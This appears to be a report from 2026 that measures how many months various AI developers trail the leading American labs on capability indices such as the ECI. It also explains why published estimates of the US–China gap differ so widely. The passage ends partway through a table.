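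To measure the backward-looking gap, we find when the leader reached the follower's score. Exact matches are rare because companies release models every few weeks or months. Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3 in the ECI data of 1 September, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6).

Counting from the weaker of these two American models overestimates the lag, because Kimi K3 is better than that model. The stronger model gives an underestimate, because OpenAI had probably passed Kimi K3's level before finishing it. The lag is therefore between these two estimates, and we can approximate it from how close Kimi K3's score is to each model's. We could also count from when the fitted American trend line passed 157.3, around 10 February.

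| Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| From GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March 2026) | 4.4 months |
| From GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 5.3 months |
| Estimated point between the two | 4.9 months |
| From the American trend line | 5.1 months |

scaling01 also fitted a line to the leading Chinese models and measured the distance between the two lines, which gave 6.1 months. This method is less sensitive to the luck of a single release, and it reveals whether the gap is growing. But it can miss a real change of pace, and if Kimi K3 was the beginning of one, the line would register it only after several more releases.

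All four figures in the table are lags at release, and a lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. No other Chinese model in Epoch AI's table had passed Kimi K3 by 1 September, so China's lag had grown from 4.4–5.3 months to 5.9–6.8 months. A measurement taken on the day of a Chinese release will therefore show a smaller lag than one taken six weeks later. This is one reason Epoch AI's earlier comparison found such a wide range, with Chinese models trailing by four to 14 months since 2023.

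The projected gap was longer. scaling01 extended the Chinese trend line and predicted that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview's estimated score on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. The 90% band around the line gave a range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Extending Moonshot's steeper line gave 8.6 months. These forecasts assume that the trends continue, and the bands don't account for the possibility that they won't.

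Converting points to months at a fixed rate works only while the leader keeps improving at that rate. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. At 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months.

### Both races in one table

Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, published in mid-2026, covers both races and includes models released up to 16 June. The comparison below matches one or two models from each follower with the first model from an American competitor that scored about as high. Claude Fable 5 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 0.3 and 0.2 points lower than their matches, differences far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

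| Follower's model | Score (90% interval) | Released | First match | Lag at release | Lag on 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) | 19 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 0.5 months | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) | 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 1.5 months | 1.8 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | 154.3 (148.8–161.3) | 17 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 2.2 months | 6.1 months |
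| Meta, Muse Spark | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) | 8 April 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | 3.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 (150.8–160.4) | 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 6.0 months | 6.9 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) | 17 April 2026 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 8.3 months | 10.3 months |

Qwen3.7-Max was the strongest Chinese model in the table. If the American race means OpenAI against Anthropic, it was much closer than the race with China. The lag at release was 47 days between the two American companies and six months for China. On 16 June, the gaps were 1.8 months and 6.9 months, respectively.

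The difference shrinks if we count more American companies. Google was two weeks behind when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it then didn't improve its score for four months. By mid-June, xAI and Meta were both about six months behind, almost as far as China. So the claim that American companies are within weeks of each other applies only to the top two or three.

xAI's estimated lag depends on which of its two models in the table we pick. Grok 4.20 was 2.2 months behind when it was released. Grok 4.3 Beta came out two months later but was much weaker. It scored slightly below GPT-5, which was more than eight months older, so using it alone would place xAI well behind China. In March, Arena voters placed xAI only about a month behind Anthropic, closer than either model's score suggests.

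The intervals around the scores make all of these figures uncertain. The intervals for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro overlap almost completely, so the scores don't show which model is better. The top of Qwen3.7-Max's interval is 160.4. If that were its true score and the American scores stayed the same, GPT-5.5 Pro would be the first American model to score higher, and China's lag at release would fall from six months to less than one.

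That case is less likely than the interval alone suggests. Every model's score depends on the same two fixed points, at 130 and 150, so models above 150 probably share part of their error. If the scale is stretched or compressed above 150, American and Chinese scores move together and the lag changes little.

Later data also indicate how far the results can move. Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as new results come in. When Claude Fable 5 entered the index in June, ProPakistani, a news site, reported it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161 to 160. Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 points behind in the mid-2026 table and 0.8 ahead in the data of 1 September.

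That last change reversed the two companies' positions. By the table's rule, OpenAI had now been behind for 84 days, since the release of Claude Fable 5. But at the usual pace, 0.8 points is only about three weeks of progress. A precise number of days is meaningless here, so it is safer to call the two companies level.

China's position was steadier, but it also shifted. In the September data, Qwen3.7-Max moved from just below Gemini 3 Pro to just above it. Its nearest match became GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out about three weeks after Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3.7-Max's lag at release therefore fell from 6.0 to 5.2 months, although each score had changed by less than half a point. Reporting a range of 5.2 to 6.0 months would have avoided this false precision.

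### What can distort the result

The most serious problem is that developers can train their models toward the tests. When a benchmark's questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data by accident, or a developer may train the model on very similar ones. Keeping the questions private makes this harder.

Researchers compared closed and open-weight models in the first half of 2026, using nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, they set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first reached each score an open-weight model did the same. This gave them about 110 gaps. Open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The results were similar when the researchers limited the open-weight group to Chinese models, at least from July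 2024 onwards.

This suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half. Epoch AI likewise sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train harder for benchmarks, which would make the ECI understate their lag. But two problems with the private tests would favour closed models and make the gap look too long. First, to keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. Second, some of the tests were not fully private. OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and companies have seen questions from another test when it ran on their servers.

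The researchers also had to decide which gaps to accept, because few benchmarks had results for every important model. They delegated most of these decisions to Claude Opus 4.7 and overruled some. The private tests are probably more accurate than the public ones, but the estimate of "8 to 10 months" is less precise than it sounds.

Another distortion comes from scores that can't go above 100%. As a leader approaches the top of a test, each further point gets harder to gain, and a follower in the middle of the range seems to catch up. Under the ECI's formula, going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 68%. In an index that adds up percentages, the second gain is more than three times as large. The ECI avoids this because its scale has no upper limit.

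Correcting for this does not remove all of China's apparent progress. scaling01 applied such a correction to the Artificial Analysis index and found that Moonshot and Z.ai still had faster bursts of improvement than the American companies. He offers several explanations, including that they trained on the outputs of stronger models, that they practiced on well-known tests, and that following is easier than leading. He had also chosen the two fastest-rising Chinese companies, which would make Chinese progress look better than it was.

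Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Two-thirds of the tests covered vision or work as an agent. None covered long documents, cybersecurity or biology, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. When Epoch AI ran FrontierMath, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Epoch AI reduces the effect of selective publication by running its own tests and using independent rankings, although some of its data still come from developers.

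Arena scores may reflect a different kind of selection, because a company may be able to test several versions of a model on the site and publish only the one voters like best. Stanford HAI cites research that raises this concern and finds that extra data from Arena can help a developer do better on Arena-style tests. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using special versions of Llama 4 to improve its ranking, which Meta disputed.

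Some benchmarks also contain many invalid questions. A review cited by the AI Index found that the share ranged from 2% to 42% across nine widely used tests. These errors don't obviously favour either country, but they add noise, which matters most when models' scores are close. A few faulty questions could easily reverse the order of OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would take many to erase a six-month lag.

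## How close the leading American companies are to one another

OpenAI once had a much longer lead than any American company has today. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and according to Epoch AI, no model beat it on the ECI until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus 352 days later, in February 2024. Claude 3 Opus scored only about 0.3 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Google took 14 months to pass GPT-4 on the index.

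No model has led for as long since. The next longest leads were 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 days for its o1-mini, and 84 days for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Seventeen models took first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks. One reason leads are shorter is that the best score now rises faster. Before the first reasoning models, it rose by 6 points a year, less than half the current pace.

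### Records and changes of leader

o1 held the ECI record at the start of 2025. The table lists every model that set a new one between then and August 2026, using Epoch AI's scores of 1 September.

| Released | Model | Company | Score | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.6 | 16 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 |
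| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.1 | 23 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 |
| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | about 85 |

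The median time between records is 49 days. Three of the models (o3-pro, GPT-5 Pro and Claude Fable 5) beat the previous record by less than a point, a margin that could easily be noise. Without them, the median would rise only to about 53 days, although GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for more than four months.

These companies overtake each other less often than the seven-week figure suggests, because that figure also counts the times a company beat its own best model, as OpenAI often did. Between 31 March 2025 and early September 2026, the record passed from one company to another only five times, or once every three and a half months on average. OpenAI held it for about three-quarters of that period, in stretches of 216 and 180 days, while Google held it twice, for 16 and 23 days.

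The last of the five changes came in September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on the 1st (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The companies' next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, took the top two places in Hong's test of office work.

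First place changed more often on the Artificial Analysis index, at least five times between January and November 2026. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* described the start of the year as a three-way tie. Claude Opus 4.6 took first place in February, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Two weeks later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took the lead with 57 points, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Anthropic led again by August. The table shows each company's best score at four points in the year. The January scores come from an older, easier version of the index, so scores are comparable only within a row.

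| Date in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 8 November | 59 | 57 | 60 |
| 17 November | 65 | 62 | 60 |

Google was eight points behind on 27 October and one point ahead less than two weeks later, after it released Gemini 4 Carbon. Its lead ended on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 (Voss 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance*). OpenAI and Google were both eight days behind by the backward-looking measure on 17 November, when Artificial Analysis published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, because no Anthropic model before Fable 5.2 had outscored theirs. Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Kan and colleagues consider the model an impressive improvement but overrated.

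A small lead on this index can also disappear without either company doing anything. In early September, eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* reported that Fable 5.1 had won on both of Artificial Analysis' main indices. Artificial Analysis then updated the tests in its main index, and by 9 September the two models were level on both indices, according to its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). That week, Artificial Analysis (2026) also published results from a test of how well models answer questions about long professional documents. GPT-6 Astra got 33.2% of the tasks fully right, and Fable 5.1 got 26.2%.

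The two companies are also strong in different fields. Lee puts Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on the ECI's software engineering version, though GPT-6 Astra leads overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 at building 3D scenes and controlling robots, but it did no better than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' coding index, and Kan and colleagues also thought it weak at software engineering. If coding matters most for speeding up AI research, Anthropic's position may be better than its overall score suggests.

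Customers have reason to care about even a short lead. Several business executives told Axios in the spring that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could switch (*AI's endless game of thrones*). Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, had just begun offering more of OpenAI's models to its cloud customers.

### How far behind each company is

The newest models in Epoch AI's September data came out on 13 August 2026. On that day, the five American companies stood as follows.

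| Company | Best model | Score | When an American rival first scored higher | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 9 June 2026 | 2.1 months |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 March 2026 | 5.3 months |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 February 2026 | 6.2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 5 February 2026 | 6.2 months |

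On the ECI in August, the top two of the five leading American companies were effectively level, and the other three were clearly behind.

Anthropic had been much further behind a year earlier. When it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, OpenAI had been at that level for 5.5 months. The lag at release fell to 3.6 months with Claude Opus 4.5 in November and 1.8 months with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It rose to 2.8 months with Claude Opus 4.8 in May, and Fable 5 then eliminated it. Yet on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Opus 4.5 was only one point behind first place in January. The index emphasizes coding and agent tasks, which probably explains part of the difference.

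Google's position changed more than any other leading company's. It held the ECI record for three weeks in late 2025. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.3 months behind on Epoch AI's September scores, though two weeks behind on its earlier scores. Google's best score then didn't improve for almost six months, and its lag reached eight months just before it released Gemini 3.7 Flash. Every Gemini model Google added in this period belonged to its smaller, cheaper lines, so the lag was partly due to Google having no new flagship to test. Its autumn models then brought it back to the front on the Artificial Analysis index.

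xAI has lost ground on the ECI. Grok 4 was 2.8 months behind when it came out in July 2025, and Grok 4.20 was three months behind in February 2026. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, released in July and August, were 6.9 and 6.2 months behind. It was Grok 4.6 that Artificial Analysis ranked level with OpenAI's best model, so the two indices disagree about xAI by about four months. xAI is probably closer in everyday usefulness than in general ability.

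Meta, by contrast, fell far behind after the disappointing Llama 4 in April 2025. It returned a year later with Muse Spark, which was 4.6 months behind at release. After two updates that summer, the lag was around six to seven months.

An estimate from early 2026 covers a longer period. It compares each company's best ECI score with a straight trend line for the frontier, which rises by about 15 points a year, and converts the difference into months. The table shows each company's smallest and largest lags since spring 2024. A negative number means the company was ahead of the line.

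| Company | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 months (Dec 2024) | 5.7 months (Sept 2024) |
| Google | −0.6 months (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 months (July 2025) | 11.5 months (Apr 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (Feb 2025) | 7.1 months (Feb 2025) |
| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (Feb 2026) |

These lags measure how far each company was behind the line, not how far it was behind a rival. Even OpenAI was almost six months behind the line in September 2024, shortly before it released its first reasoning models. A company's lag drops suddenly with each release, which is why Anthropic's largest and smallest lags both occurred in February 2025: 7.1 months just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.2 months just after. A company's largest lag therefore depends heavily on how long it waits between releases. Meta's lag of 19.5 months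 is too long to explain this way, and Meta had made up most of it by August.

### Whether Anthropic is improving faster than OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both released strong models on 5 February 2026, so that day is a fair starting point for comparing how fast they have improved since. By 9 June, Anthropic's best ECI score had risen from 155.0 to 162.5, or 22 points a year. OpenAI's had risen from 156.2 to 161.7, or 16 points a year.

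Nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's gain came from Fable 5, which it released on the last day of this period. If the period had ended one day earlier, Anthropic's pace would have been 8 points a year, half of OpenAI's. The 90% interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159.3 to 165.8, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

The difference had mostly disappeared by September. In Lee's scores, GPT-6 Astra was about 10 points above OpenAI's February model, and Fable 5.1 was about 9 points above Anthropic's. The figures are rough because Epoch AI had recalculated the index in the meantime, but they give no good reason to think either company is improving faster. A comparison over a few months mostly depends on which company released a model last.

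### Models that outsiders cannot use

All of these lags count from public release, not from the day a company's own staff could first use a model. The public gap and the actual one are related by simple arithmetic:

public gap = actual gap + follower's release delay − leader's release delay

If two companies wait equally long before releasing a model, the gap between their public releases matches the real gap. The race looks closer than it is if the leader waits longer, and less close if the follower does. A long enough wait by the leader may even make the follower seem to be ahead.

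Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026, shows how large this effect can be. In March, the best public models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's was ahead by 3.6 points. But Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview, which was probably stronger than either, and it released nothing comparable to the public until Fable 5 in June.

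Digital Applied (2026) collected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, a week after Fable 5 came out. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 82.6% for GPT-5.5. So almost four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, no other company's public model on the list had come close to its score. The test covers Anthropic's strongest field, and companies reported most of the scores themselves, so the overall gap is probably smaller. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April, scored about as high on the ECI as Mythos Preview's estimated 161.

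GPT-5.5 Pro was released 58 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, so Anthropic reached this level first unless OpenAI's own staff had used GPT-5.5 Pro for longer than that before its release. Anthropic would have been four weeks ahead if OpenAI's staff had used it for one month, and OpenAI would have been two months ahead if they had used it for four. This assumes that the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff had in February was as good as the one the company later announced.

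OpenAI has not always released its models quickly. According to Epoch AI's records, it announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. The first change of leader in the table of records, when Google overtook OpenAI on 31 March 2025, fell between those dates. OpenAI may therefore never have been behind, though the early version of o3 may have been weaker than the released one. There is less evidence about GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI lists results for a pre-release version, so OpenAI had a model ready for outside testing before the release, but the list does not give a date for that version.

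Less is known about Google. Epoch AI lists one unreleased system from Google DeepMind, AI co-mathematician, dated 8 May 2026. So Google had some unreleased capability during the months when its public scores did not improve, though perhaps only in mathematics.

US export-control requirements forced the suspension of Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its public release. Fable 5 still held the ECI record, but Anthropic's strongest generally available model was then Claude Opus 4.8, which was weaker than GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI therefore led in what customers could buy, while Anthropic led slightly in the rankings and perhaps by more in what its staff could use.

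For the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, this uncertainty is larger than the public gap. Since June, they have been between a few days and almost three months apart, while the longest known release delay is almost four months. We can be confident that they are close, but much less confident about which is ahead.

### What the companies know about each other

A company decides how much time it can spend on safety based on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is, and it may be wrong. It knows its own unreleased models but usually sees only its rivals' public ones. Suppose two companies are level and both hold models back for three months. If each compares its newest internal model with the other's newest public one, both will think they are three months ahead. If each instead assumes that its rival has a much better unreleased model, both will think they are behind. A company will find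 it easier to slow down if it thinks it is ahead than if it thinks it is behind.

The leading American companies know each other's public models very well. A competitor can buy access on the day of release and run any test it likes, and independent testers publish rankings within days. The September launches suggest that the companies know much less about each other's unreleased models. eWeek reports that Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra mostly with its own earlier model. Neither could test the other's new model, which was not out yet, so each learned how the two compared at about the same time as its customers did.

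Companies sometimes reveal to rivals how advanced their models are. OpenAI announced o3 almost four months before releasing it, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview two months before Fable 5. These announcements may reassure customers and investors, but a competitor also learns from them that it is further behind than the public rankings suggest.

Rivals learn some of the rest from leaks, and the leaks that reach the press are often about money. In one week in April, Axios described a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had missed its own targets for revenue and users, and another by *The Information* that its finance chief had privately doubted whether it could pay for future computing power. A rival could learn from these reports that OpenAI was under financial pressure, but not how good its next model was. The companies are also bad at predicting their own results, so they are probably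 no better at predicting each other's. Anthropic had aimed for $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and reached it eight months early.

Employees who change companies can tell their new employer roughly which methods worked and how far along a project was, although confidentiality agreements should limit this and the knowledge goes out of date within months. FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a forecast from the beginning of the year, says that OpenAI has lost a lot of talent and that Anthropic has the lowest attrition of the leading companies. If that is right, OpenAI's rivals probably know more about OpenAI than it knows about Anthropic. But this is one forecaster's opinion, and the forecast does not say where the people who left OpenAI went.

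No source of this kind reliably shows whether a quiet rival has slowed down. Between February and August 2026, Google released no Gemini model that improved on its best ECI score. Outsiders couldn't tell whether it was struggling, testing a finished model or saving its computing power for a larger one. A competitor that stopped worrying about Google in the summer would have had to change its mind by the start of November.

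## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

In 2026, published estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones ranged from a couple of weeks to nine months. Almost everyone who made an estimate thought American companies were ahead. They disagreed about which tests to trust and which date to measure the lag from, and a single new model could make a recent estimate obsolete.

### The average since 2023

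Epoch AI made the longest-running comparison, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day since early 2023, it calculated how much earlier an American model had first scored more than one point higher than that day's best Chinese model. Through December 2025, China was seven months behind on average.

The longest lag was 14 months and ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. The shortest was four months. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old. The two closest, both from Alibaba, scored about a point and a half lower.

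### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, runs its own tests of Chinese models. CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be China's best model when it came out in November 2025. It scored 93.1% on one mathematics test, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. But it fixed only 56.2% of a set of real software faults, compared with 66.7% for Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months older.

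In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. CAISI (2026) used a method much like the ECI's, but applied it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks. It estimated the models' abilities from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, with 95% intervals of about 28 points either way. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Claude Opus 4.6 should succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

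The gap varied greatly between tests.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, unpublished (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
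| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

A buyer might hardly notice the difference between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on the first three tests, but Opus 4.6 is 14 to 17 points ahead on the last three. DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4 Pro look about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so its choice deserves more trust than DeepSeek's. But CAISI is a US government agency, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. The article also notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one. CAISI did reproduce DeepSeek's published score on the science test, so a faulty setup is unlikely to explain the poor results on other tests.

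CAISI's next evaluation was more favourable to China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released a little over four months earlier. Z.ai had rated the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of three weeks to two months.

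By CAISI's measure, China's overall lag had shrunk from about eight months to six. But China showed no sign of catching up on PortBench, an unpublished software test. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and far below Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 60.7%.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, American officials and executives thought Chinese models would take longer to come close to American ones. In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not expected a Chinese model to come so close to the best American ones for another six months. Elon Musk had suggested it might happen by the first quarter of 2027.

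Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in an analysis called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional view that Chinese models lag American ones by six to eight months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* summarizes his argument under a headline that puts the new gap at a couple of weeks.

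There is some basis for measuring the gap in weeks, because Kimi K3 was only five to seven weeks behind on the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, it was also as good as Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. This skill helps AI research by making experiments faster and cheaper.

Fedasiuk argued in The Nightly (2026) that if Chinese models kept improving in this way, competition between the two countries would shift from building frontier AI to using it.

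Nathan Lambert, who used to build open-weight models at the Allen Institute for AI, was more cautious. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine. He meant this to apply either to China or to open-weight models in general, and he based it on Moonshot's release materials and several independent rankings rather than a calculation. He ranked Moonshot third in the world, behind Anthropic and OpenAI but ahead of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. He thought China might take the lead outright, although he still expected American companies to make the best models.

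In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated the lag at four months at least and most likely about six. One reason was that Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, which typically uses far more tokens than the American models use on similar tests. He also expected Kimi K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks.

Mowshowitz added that China was fewer months behind than before, but that models now improved more each month. The ECI supports this. Before the first reasoning models, the best score rose by 6 points a year, so a seven-month lag equaled about 3.5 points. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, a five-month lag equals almost 6 points. China could therefore be fewer months behind than its historical average but further behind in ability.

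Kimi K3's lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI was near the top of Lambert's range, but the projected gap was much longer. If Z.ai kept improving at its recent pace, scaling01 expected it to match Claude Mythos Preview's estimated score 6.6 to 12.5 months after that model's April launch. The central estimate was 8.8 months, close to Moonshot's 8.6.

Kimi K3's weakest known area was cyberattacks. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested it on 41 tasks in which a model had to turn a known software flaw into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in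 one of ten attempts, which four closed models had done before it. The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on command-line tasks, against 88.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, it trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, so Fable 5's answer should beat Kimi K3's in about 63% of comparisons.

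Mozilla also used data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Open-weight models reached a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open-weight models could.

Fedasiuk's claim was therefore right about web pages and a few other kinds of programming. The evidence better supports a gap of four to six months in general ability, and the cyber tests suggest that the gap was larger for some of the most dangerous skills.

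### From Kimi K3.1 Pro to December

Moonshot's next flagship narrowed the gap again. Raschka measured the gap on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which uses a common scale over time even as the tests in the firm's main index change. For each open-weight model, he counted the days between the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as high and the publication of the open model's weights.

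Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after the 1 September release of Claude Fable 5.1, the American model it matched. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. Counting from 23 October, when customers could first pay to use Kimi K3.1 Pro, the initial lag was 52 days.

The same method put DeepSeek's R1 130 days behind in January 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. The lag at release has fallen across these three Chinese flagships, but three models are too few to establish a trend. Kimi K3's lag of about three months is twice its lag on Artificial Analysis' main index and much shorter than its lag on the ECI, even though the count starts 11 days later.

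Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an early test of the forecasts from July. It scored above Claude Fable 5 on the Progress Index, and Fable 5's ECI score in July was about a point below the estimate for Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro also beats Fable 5 on the ECI, Moonshot had roughly reached Mythos Preview's level by 23 October. That was 6.5 months after Mythos Preview's launch and two weeks before the earliest date in scaling01's 90% range for Moonshot. But Kimi K3 did much better on Artificial Analysis' main index than on the ECI, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may likewise do better on the Progress Index than on the ECI.

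In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, another candidate for China's best model. Bloomberg reported Alibaba's claim that it performs as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's models (*Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). Raschka's comparison of open-weight models leaves it out because Alibaba kept the weights private. If the claim is right, China was less than three months behind in December. But in 2026, DeepSeek and Z.ai implied lags for their own models that were at least four months shorter than the lags CAISI measured for overall ability.

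On 27 November, Ahmed warned in Tom's Hardware that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, citing limits on chips and a crackdown on distillation. A week later, Raschka gave a figure of three months. The two are compatible because Raschka measured the age of the matching American model, while Ahmed described how far behind China could fall.

### Why careful people disagree by a factor of three

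Most of the disagreement comes from a few choices, and some of them can double or triple the result on their own.

| Choice | Example | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which index | Kimi K3 at its announcement | 1.2–1.6 months (Artificial Analysis' main index) | 4.4–5.3 months (ECI) |
| Who selects the tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 months (DeepSeek) | 8 months (CAISI) |
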